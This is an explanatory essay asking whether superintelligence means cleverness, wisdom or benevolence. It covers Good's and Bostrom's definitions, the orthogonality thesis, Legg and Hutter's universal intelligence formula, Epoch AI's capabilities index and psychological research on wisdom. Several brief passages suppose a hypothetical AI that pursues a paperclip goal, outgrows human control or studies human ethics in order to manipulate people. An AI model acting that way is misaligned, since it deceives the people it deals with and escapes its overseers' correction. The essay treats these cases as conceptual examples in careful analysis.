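# Is superintelligence a matter of cleverness, wisdom or benevolence?

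## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what is in dispute?

Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Most people who use the word have a future artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but they disagree about what "better" covers. Some take it to mean more of a single general ability, the one that lets people solve problems of every sort. Others hold that an intellect without wisdom, understanding or any concern for others would lack part of what makes a mind better, however many problems it could solve. Companies and governments now use the word, with their own definitions, for things they hope to build or control. How people prepare will depend on whether they expect a wise machine or a merely clever one.

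The word "superintelligence" predates the computer. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to about 1822, and a University of Nottingham blog post traces its history "from the divine to the digital". Ordinary usage is still loose. Merriam-Webster applies the word to anything that surpasses humans in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of it, and one of its sample sentences describes teenagers whose gift for empathy gives them "an emotional superintelligence". The narrower technical sense goes back to the 1960s.

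### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" rather than "superintelligence". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his definition: a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, so long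 as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good defined his machine by comparison with a clever man, but his argument uses only one of the intellectual activities in the definition, the design of machines. A system that was superb at engineering and hopeless at judging what to do with the results would still set off the explosion. Good added docility as a separate proviso, and docility is less than benevolence, since a docile machine will obey anybody. He had taken the same line six years earlier, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He assumed that people would have to supply the aim. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's definition to a later generation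 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes it in full and uses the term "superhuman intelligence".

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought wisdom into the definition. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outstrips even the ablest people in almost every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because Bostrom did not count them as intellects and because they perform much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

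Bostrom kept the three examples, including general wisdom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and added that the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify because it was smart only in one narrow domain. In the same paper he wrote that a superintelligence whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible "seems perfectly possible", so general wisdom as he meant it cannot have included choosing a sensible ultimate goal. He argued that, to the extent that ethical questions have answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than humans do, and that the same was true of questions about policy and long-term planning. Its designers, however, would choose its original motivations. This suggests that he meant wisdom in a narrower sense, as knowledge and judgement that a system could use for any purpose or not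 use at all.

In a short essay called *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". This definition no longer named wisdom directly, but it still included it, because he listed wisdom, creativity and social intuition among the capacities he meant by "intelligence".

Five years later, the book *Superintelligence* (2014) left it out. The definition, as Müller and Cannon quote it, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", with no list of examples. Bostrom again took no position on conscious experience. He also made no assumption about whether a machine's thoughts could truly be about things in the way human thoughts are. He believed they could, but thought the question made no difference to his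 subject.

*Superintelligence* gives good reason to doubt that wisdom is one of the "domains of interest". In a passage that Pollock's reading notes on the book reproduce at length, Bostrom describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He then imagines an organisation with a very large and very well coordinated staff of knowledge workers, which can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It also gets a few big questions entirely wrong, neglects the risks to its own survival, and collapses after a short burst of growth. Bostrom says the organisation was still a superintelligence if its collective intelligence was high enough. He warns against rolling every admirable trait into "one giant amorphous concept of mental functioning", and says that powerful intelligent systems can be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise".

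The passage also differs from the earlier papers in counting a sufficiently capable organisation as a superintelligence. Bostrom by then distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed (a mind like ours, only faster), collective (many smaller intellects working together) and quality (a mind that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all). *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, adds that such systems might differ in many other ways, including "nice vs. nasty".

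In an interview about the book, Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, asked Bostrom whether the word "cognitive" narrowed the range of capacities in question. Bostrom replied that cognitive performance would include understanding what other people are thinking and trying to do, and that a superintelligence would be at least as good at this as any human. He distinguished this understanding from a wish to help those people. He complained that the word "empathy" is used for both, and pointed to psychopaths, who are often good at understanding other people's minds but are not moved by their pain.

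Neither Good nor Bostrom made benevolence part of the definition, and both treated it as something people would have to put in. Bostrom named wisdom as an example in his 1998 definition, but in 2014 he wrote that a superintelligence might lack it. It is also unclear where superintelligence begins. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, on which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes that this is vague, and that the "many" is needed because machines have long beaten people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom's wordings do not specify how many domains are enough or who decides which ones are of interest.

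### The terms, in one game of chess

Several of the words in this dispute have similar meanings in ordinary speech. Müller and Cannon mention a case that helps to distinguish them, in which an adult plays chess against a young child.

Cleverness, which philosophers call instrumental intelligence, is skill at finding effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. An adult playing chess uses it to see a checkmate four moves ahead, and a chess program has a great deal of it, but only within the game. General intelligence is the full range of human-like cognitive abilities, including reflection on goals. The adult can ask what the game is for, or notice that something more important needs doing. Müller and Cannon stress that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like.

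Wisdom is good judgement about which goals to pursue, how far to trust one's own view, and what a situation calls for. Here, that probably means keeping the game close and narrowly losing. The adult who sees this and plays accordingly may be no better at calculating than one who wins in twelve moves.

Benevolence is wanting others to fare well for their own sake. An adult shows benevolence by deliberately losing a board game to a child so that the child will have a happy afternoon. Another adult might make the same moves to impress the child's parents, and nobody could tell the two motives apart from the moves alone.

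Understanding is grasping what things are and what they mean, which is different from producing correct outputs about them. The adult knows what a game is and what losing one is like for a six-year-old. A program can find better moves than the adult without knowing either. Care means being moved by how things turn out, for oneself or for others. An adult who feels sad when the child is about to cry has it, and so does an adult who cannot bear to lose.

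An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. If the adult's final goal is for the child to have a happy afternoon, losing convincingly is an instrumental goal, and the adult will drop it if the child turns out to hate being humoured.

### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument over superintelligence consists of people answering different questions in the same words. There are at least four.

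1. How should people use the word "superintelligence"?
2. Could a system surpass humans in every field and still lack wisdom or benevolence?
3. Do wisdom and benevolence tend to come with capability in practice, in the systems that people actually build?
4. Which of these qualities should people try to build?

Suppose a single machine had the same profile as Bostrom's doomed organisation. It is better than any human specialist at engineering, finance, persuasion and nearly everything else, but it fails to see a danger that will destroy it and everyone around it. This machine is a superintelligence under the 2014 definition but not under the 1998 definition, because it falls short in general wisdom. People who use different definitions can still agree about everything the machine would do. They can also agree that such a machine is possible, that developers will seldom produce one, perhaps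 because a system that learns from human writing picks up some human prudence, and that nobody should try to build it.

People can define "superintelligence" in whatever way is most useful. A poor definition will cause confusion, but it won't make any machine safer or more dangerous, and no definition can settle what is possible. If wisdom is part of the meaning of "superintelligence", then an unwise superintelligence is a contradiction. But a machine that beats everyone at everything except wisdom would be just as powerful under another name. So the question of whether a superintelligence could be unwise is only substantive if the definition doesn't already include wisdom among the "fields" in which the system excels.

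Whether a superintelligence could be unwise also depends on what wisdom is. The 2009 blog post *If intelligence is about achieving complex goals -- what is wisdom?* proposes several ingredients: making good use of experience, breadth of ability, and attention to goals that reach beyond oneself and further into the future. A superintelligence has breadth under any of the definitions above, but not necessarily attention to larger goals. People will find an unwise superintelligence hard to imagine if they think of wisdom as making good use of experience, but easy if they think of it as attention to larger goals.

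Questions about what tends to happen need evidence from human psychology and from the behaviour of AI systems. The claim that a truly intelligent being would be wise may only be about the word "intelligent", so it does not support the conclusion, which some people draw, that the machines now being built will turn out well. Others wrongly conclude that a brilliant and heartless machine is likely because it is possible in principle. What people should try to build depends on what is possible and what tends to happen, but also on what they value and how much risk they will accept. In his mostly admiring notes on Bostrom's book, Pollock complains that as the book goes on "smart starts to predominate over wise". This objection is about priorities, so a reader could share it and still accept Bostrom's definition in full.

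Müller and Cannon suspect that the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival shifts between two meanings of "intelligence" in this way. On their reading, when defenders of the argument say that machines will outgrow human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. When they say that an intelligent machine might want anything at all, they mean cleverness. This second claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Even if the thesis is true, it does not establish how likely the first superintelligent systems are to have any particular goal.

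## Can intelligence be measured on a single scale?

Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that is far ahead in every domain clearly qualifies. It is harder to judge a machine that is ahead in forty domains and behind in five, or to compare two machines that lead in different domains, because somebody has to decide how much each domain counts. A single scale of intelligence would remove this difficulty, because every mind would have a number and a superintelligence would be one whose number was far above any human's.

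The mathematical case for a single scale is a formula that gives a score to anything that acts. The statistical case is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for the intelligence, Υ, of an agent π:

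Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An agent's score is a weighted sum, over all environments, of V, the total reward the agent can expect to earn in each one. The weight for an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), which gets smaller as the environment gets more complex.

An agent is anything, such as a program or a person pressing buttons, that picks actions based on the history so far. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the heads will change its guess and earn more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never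 exceeds 1.

Legg and Hutter needed a rule about time, because the better agent over a short period may be the worse one over a long period. They describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer does not catch up until turn 640. With a cap on total reward, each environment sets the timing of its own rewards, and that timing determines whether exploring first leads to a higher total.

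K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 as the next. Agents that favor simple explanations should do better on average, so simple environments count for more.

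The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is only one environment among infinitely many and a fairly complex one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward will beat it. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weighs how likely each one is, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and no computer can calculate Υ exactly either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but they suspected that people, whose brains specialise in processing information from human senses, might not score very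 far above some learning algorithms.

An IQ score measures how a person performs relative to a population. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not depend on how anyone else performs, and they count it as a strength that any two agents can be compared "on a single scale".

### How the weights can reverse the order

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A is excellent in the simplest and poor in the others. Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the others.

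| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Y | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Z | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525. B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so B is slightly more intelligent. If environment Y had a complexity of 3 bits instead of 2, its weight would fall to 0.125, A's total to 0.5, and B's to 0.425. A would then be well ahead, although neither agent had changed.

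Complexities can shift like this because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a "reference machine", a universal computer that someone has to choose. Switching machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians can ignore for many purposes. But here every bit doubles or halves a weight, and one bit was enough to reverse the order of A and B. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

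Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how bad the effect could get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take AIXI as built for one reference machine and construct an environment that punishes its first move for ever and rewards any other first move for ever. They then construct a second reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to zero, while agents that start with a different move score close to one. They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

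These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural. An agent that leads by a wide margin in nearly all simple environments will keep its rank after a small change in the weights. But nobody has found a natural machine to use instead. The most serious attempt was a search for a natural ranking of universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such ranking emerged. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

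Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes the alternative. Which of two agents ranks higher therefore depends on how the environments are weighted. Nothing can be better than people at everything, so a definition of superintelligence has to specify which fields matter. Bostrom's does this with the words "of interest".

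*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematical definition. Without the razor, there is no obvious reason to give simple environments most of the weight, and the definition would need another rule for weighting environments.

### Where the reward comes from

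In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what earns reward. They compare this to training an animal with treats, where the animal always wants the treat and the trainer decides which trick earns it. This lets them test an agent on any task, but the agent never chooses its own goal.

Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that seeks the least possible reward instead of the most. This agent predicts and plans as well as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score. The formula therefore measures competence only in agents that are trying to earn the reward. An agent that learned quickly and planned brilliantly but pursued a different goal could score no better than an incompetent one.

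A high Υ shows that an agent can find out what earns reward and do it, but not what the agent would choose to want if there were no reward. This is true even though the sum includes every computable environment, and so must include some that reward good judgement about what to pursue. For example, an agent might have to choose a charity's mission and earn reward only for a wise choice. But somebody would have to decide in advance which missions were wise, and the agent would be working to that person's standard. The sum would also include an environment that rewarded the foolish choices instead, and its weight would be similar because inverting a reward takes only a short addition to a program.

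### Skill or the ability to acquire it?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. If one program learns to play a new game well in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

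Legg and Hutter considered adding efficiency to their definition of intelligence, as some definitions do by referring to limited computing resources, but decided that such additions were either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would treat its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent. They noted that their measure does account for how quickly an agent learns from data, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

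That covers learning during the test but not before it. Υ depends only on what the agent does from its first turn onwards, and Leike and Hutter show that an agent can get close to the top score by memorising what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps. Such an agent would have almost maximal intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure, even though it only looked up its answers in a table. It would have little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because somebody else had done the learning. The difference matters for AI models because they train on huge amounts of text before anyone tests them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on a July benchmark built around a complex board game, whose results suggest that AI systems still struggle to learn from their own experience.

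Applying Chollet's definition requires deciding which tasks to include and how to account for what a system knew beforehand. The definition also doesn't cover what skills are used for, so a system that quickly acquires skills nobody should want it to use can still count as intelligent.

### What human test scores show

The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905, with 30 short tasks such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Psychologists have since devised many other tests, and people who do well on one sort of task tend to do well on the rest, even when the tasks have little in common. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at completing abstract patterns. Legg and Hutter describe broad agreement that the standard tests, properly used, all measure approximately the same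 thing and give stable scores that predict academic performance well.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, which he called g, explained these correlations. Statistically, g is what the different test scores have in common. It accounts for only part of a person's performance, and people with the same g can have quite different strengths. But it is the best evidence that human intelligence has something like a single main dimension.

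It is less clear what g consists of. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the correlations could be explained without it. If the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test uses a large sample of them, any two tests will share some abilities and their scores will correlate. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier for her to reason about what she reads. All three explanations predict positive correlations between tests, so the correlations alone cannot show which is right.

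If g is a single resource, a machine with far more of it should be better at everything. If g comes from overlapping abilities or from the way children develop, a machine built differently might not have a g at all. Legg and Hutter point out that examiners giving IQ tests can assume a person is not a bundle of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. A computer could be, and it could get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else.

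### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Today's AI models have something that looks like g. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests) rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's performance in one subject is a fairly good guide to its performance in another.

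Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period. If a school gave the same tests to six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, scores in all subjects would correlate strongly, mostly because of age.

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the shared ranking into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

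score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the real scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, so long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

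The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving a common-sense language test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The curve predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The gap in scores is small because WinoGrande is easy for both models. On a harder benchmark, the same difference in capability would produce a much larger gap.

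For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also predicts a different measure, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This is the best support for a single scale in AI. The index was not built to predict task length, but it did so better than most individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

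The public version of the index uses a more elaborate statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (December 2024) and its o3 scores 147.1 (April 2025). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, a 20-point gain, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes about 1.4 years.

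A model that scored 170 would not necessarily be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a step from 85 to 100. The index is therefore better evidence of which of two models is more capable than of how large the difference is.

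### Uneven abilities

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity. Its prediction errors show a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

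Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the next best sum uncorrelated with it, and so on. The main component captured about half the variation, and the benchmarks that counted most towards it all had positive weights. This is the general capability that the index measures. One other component was borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

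The figure of one half should be treated with some caution, because many models had not taken many of the tests. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that recent Claude models still had an advantage in software, although the gap in maths may be closing. In a version of the index that uses only maths benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores.

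Epoch offers two explanations for the general component, which resemble Spearman's and Thomson's explanations of g. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which would be a strange expense if all abilities improved together. This evidence is not decisive, because training on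 specialised data might also improve a model at other things.

Which world we are in determines how much a rising index should change our expectations about abilities it does not measure. In the deep world, a model with a very high score would probably also be good at things nobody had tested, whereas in the contingent world it would be good at the things its developers had worked on. If judgement about ends is a separate ability, it will improve only if somebody tries to improve it.

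### Does the index test judgement about ends?

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the abilities of AI models, divides the index's benchmarks into five groups: coding, maths, agentic tasks (in which a model takes a series of actions), knowledge and writing. None of the five is about deciding what is worth doing. In Ho and colleagues' list, the models solve competition problems, repair software, operate a computer, break into practice systems, work out where a photograph was taken and answer questions about long stories. The examiners set the goal each time, as the environment does in Legg and Hutter's formula.

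MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, comes closest to being an exception. Some of its ethics questions ask whether a described act is wrong by ordinary moral standards. A model can answer these by predicting what most people would say. That ability is useful, but it doesn't show benevolence, since a con artist needs it too.

The omission has practical causes. The index needs scores between 0% and 100%, and a proof or a program is far easier to mark than a decision about whether to write the program. Epoch also looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and still hard for current models. But the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues observe that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. This is a milder form of the reference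 machine problem, because somebody has to set the weights. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lets readers see how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included. An ability that no benchmark tests has a weight of zero. Epoch could add tests of judgement about ends if someone devised good ones, and attempts to test wisdom exist.

### Fast, numerous or better

These scales also leave out speed, which is one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, along with the collective and quality forms. Legg and Hutter's formula counts turns rather than seconds, so a copy of a human mind that ran a million times faster and made the same choices would have the same Υ as the original, although it could do a century's thinking in under an hour. Ho and colleagues say their model omits speed too, as well as price.

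The three forms are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. A large group does best when it can divide a job into parts that people can work on at the same time. Companies and governments, the most familiar examples of collective intelligence, are also slower than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company may need months to improve its security.

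Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of each form of superintelligence, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do eventually. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. A fast mind could design a better one, and so could a large enough organisation of ordinary minds. If he is right, uneven abilities matter less than they seem to, because a system good enough at research could make up for its own weaknesses. This is the best argument for treating superintelligence as one thing despite the differences between its forms.

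But it assumes that adding minds or speed keeps producing results. One reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion claimed that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much, so total progress hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, while another reader replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures are one commenter's estimates, but on either explanation a million extra researchers would add much less than a million times as much progress as one would. Indirect reach also depends on what a system tries to do, because a system that doesn't recognise a weakness, or doesn't care about it, has no reason to build something to correct it.

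### Davis's objection

Bostrom's critics have questioned how quickly his argument moves from intelligence to power. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, Davis (2015) summarises Bostrom as arguing that human-level AI will lead fairly soon to an "almost omnipotent" superintelligence, with possibly disastrous results, and finds a number of flaws in the argument. A single scale can make the conclusion look more secure than it is, because it encourages the assumptions that machines will pass human level on the way up and that their power will rise with their score. Both assumptions need separate evidence. How fast a system could raise its own score depends on how hard further improvements turn out to be, and how much power a score brings depends on what the system can reach and who resists it. Epoch similarly notes that even if its index is linear, other things people care about may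 not be linear in it.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale. It requires only that a system greatly outperform people in the domains that matter, and he could reply that ability in engineering, strategy and persuasion is enough to make a system dangerous, even if nobody can combine those abilities into one score. This answers the objection about measurement, but it does not show that such a system would be almost omnipotent or that it would arrive soon.

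Davis mainly disputes Bostrom's view that making an AI behave ethically is especially difficult. Rising general capability offers Davis some support, since a more capable system should be better at learning what people approve of, just as it is better at learning law or chemistry. Bostrom can answer that the hard part is getting the system to act on what it has learned. No score on either scale would settle this disagreement, because a system that studied human ethics to manipulate people could do as well on every test as one that studied it to behave ethically.

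## How does wisdom differ from cleverness?

A person who studies ethics to manipulate people may be very clever, but Aristotle denied that such a person could be wise. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target we set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom, which enables someone to act well in life, requires a good target as well as cleverness, because good intentions achieve little without a way to carry them out.

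### Why Aristotle's wise person has to be good

According to Aristotle, people decide what to do by reasoning from a belief about what is best to an action. Reasoning can't supply that belief, so a person has to see what is best, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees it correctly, because wickedness deceives people about it. A bad person may reason faultlessly but starts from a false belief. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

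A burglar who plans a robbery perfectly and gets away with it is clever but not wise. Aristotle says that a clever bad man has in one sense deliberated correctly, since he got what he was after, but what he got was "a great evil". To be wise, the burglar would have to deliberate well about how to live, not just about burglary. Someone who arrives at the right action through bad reasoning isn't wise either.

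Being good also depends on being wise. Children and animals can be naturally brave or fair, but Aristotle says these dispositions are harmful when reason doesn't guide them, just as a strong body that can't see may stumble badly. A powerful machine that wished everybody well but had poor judgement could do harm in the same way.

The argument depends on the claim that only good people can see what is best. Wrongdoing often does distort people's judgement. An embezzler may persuade himself that the company owes him the money, but another may know that stealing is wrong and do it anyway. Aristotle can reply that the second man isn't wise, because practical wisdom directs action and this man only judges his own conduct. The conclusion then holds because Aristotle reserves the word "wisdom" for knowledge that a person acts on. Whether somebody could have all of that knowledge without being good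 remains an open question.

### How psychologists score wisdom

Psychologists published very little on wisdom before the 1980s. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, write that since 1990 there have been almost as many definitions of wisdom as teams studying it. The definitions differ most on whether wisdom includes good aims, a question Aristotle asked.

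Paul Baltes's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin produced the first formal measure in 1990. The group treated wisdom as a kind of expertise, like a chess master's, except that its subject is the conduct of life and its problems have no agreed solutions. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, an interviewer presents a dilemma, such as "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away", and asks what one could consider and do. The participant thinks aloud, and trained coders rate the answer on five criteria:

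- factual knowledge about human nature and how lives usually go
- knowledge of strategies for handling life's decisions, including how to give advice
- awareness of context, such as a person's age, culture and period of history
- tolerance of other people's values
- recognition of uncertainty, and ways of dealing with it

Someone who only said that fifteen is too young would probably score poorly on most of these. They might do better by asking whether the girl is trying to escape a violent home, whether people in her community usually marry early, and what she could do now that would leave her free to change her mind. But the coders rate the answer, so a marriage broker who stood to earn a fee from the wedding could ask the same questions and score just as well without caring about the girl.

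The psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998) makes concern for others part of the definition of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises wisdom in this theory as using knowledge and skill to achieve the common good. Guided by positive ethical values, a wise person balances her own interests against those of other people and of society, and the short term against the long term. A mayor deciding whether to close a polluting factory would weigh her chances of re-election, the workers' jobs and the town's health, both next year and thirty years from now. Sternberg also counts changing the situation as a wise response, so she might find the money for filters instead. The marriage broker isn't wise by this definition, however good his answer, because his skill serves only himself.

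In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers formed a task force to agree on a shared definition, which Grossmann and colleagues published in 2020. Their model combines metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, with moral aims. A wise person considers several perspectives, reflects, fits the solution to the situation and recognises the limits of her knowledge. As Dong and colleagues describe the model, she does this to balance her interests with other people's, pursue the truth, and acknowledge the humanity she shares with people outside her group.

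This makes good aims part of wisdom again, but the researchers put them there by agreeing on a definition. They would need measurements to show that people who think in these careful ways usually have moral aims as well, because a definition can't show that.

### Are intelligent people wiser?

Dong and colleagues combined studies that had measured both wisdom and intelligence. Across 56 correlations from 17 samples of participants, the average was only 0.115. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 54% chance of being above average in wisdom. The average was the same in published and unpublished studies, so researchers were probably not hiding disappointing results. By contrast, scores on different mental tests correlate strongly enough to suggest a general factor.

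The average combines two ways of measuring wisdom. In performance measures, such as the Berlin paradigm, other people judge what a participant says, and the average correlation with intelligence was 0.15. In self-report measures, participants rate how well statements such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life" describe them, and the average correlation was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

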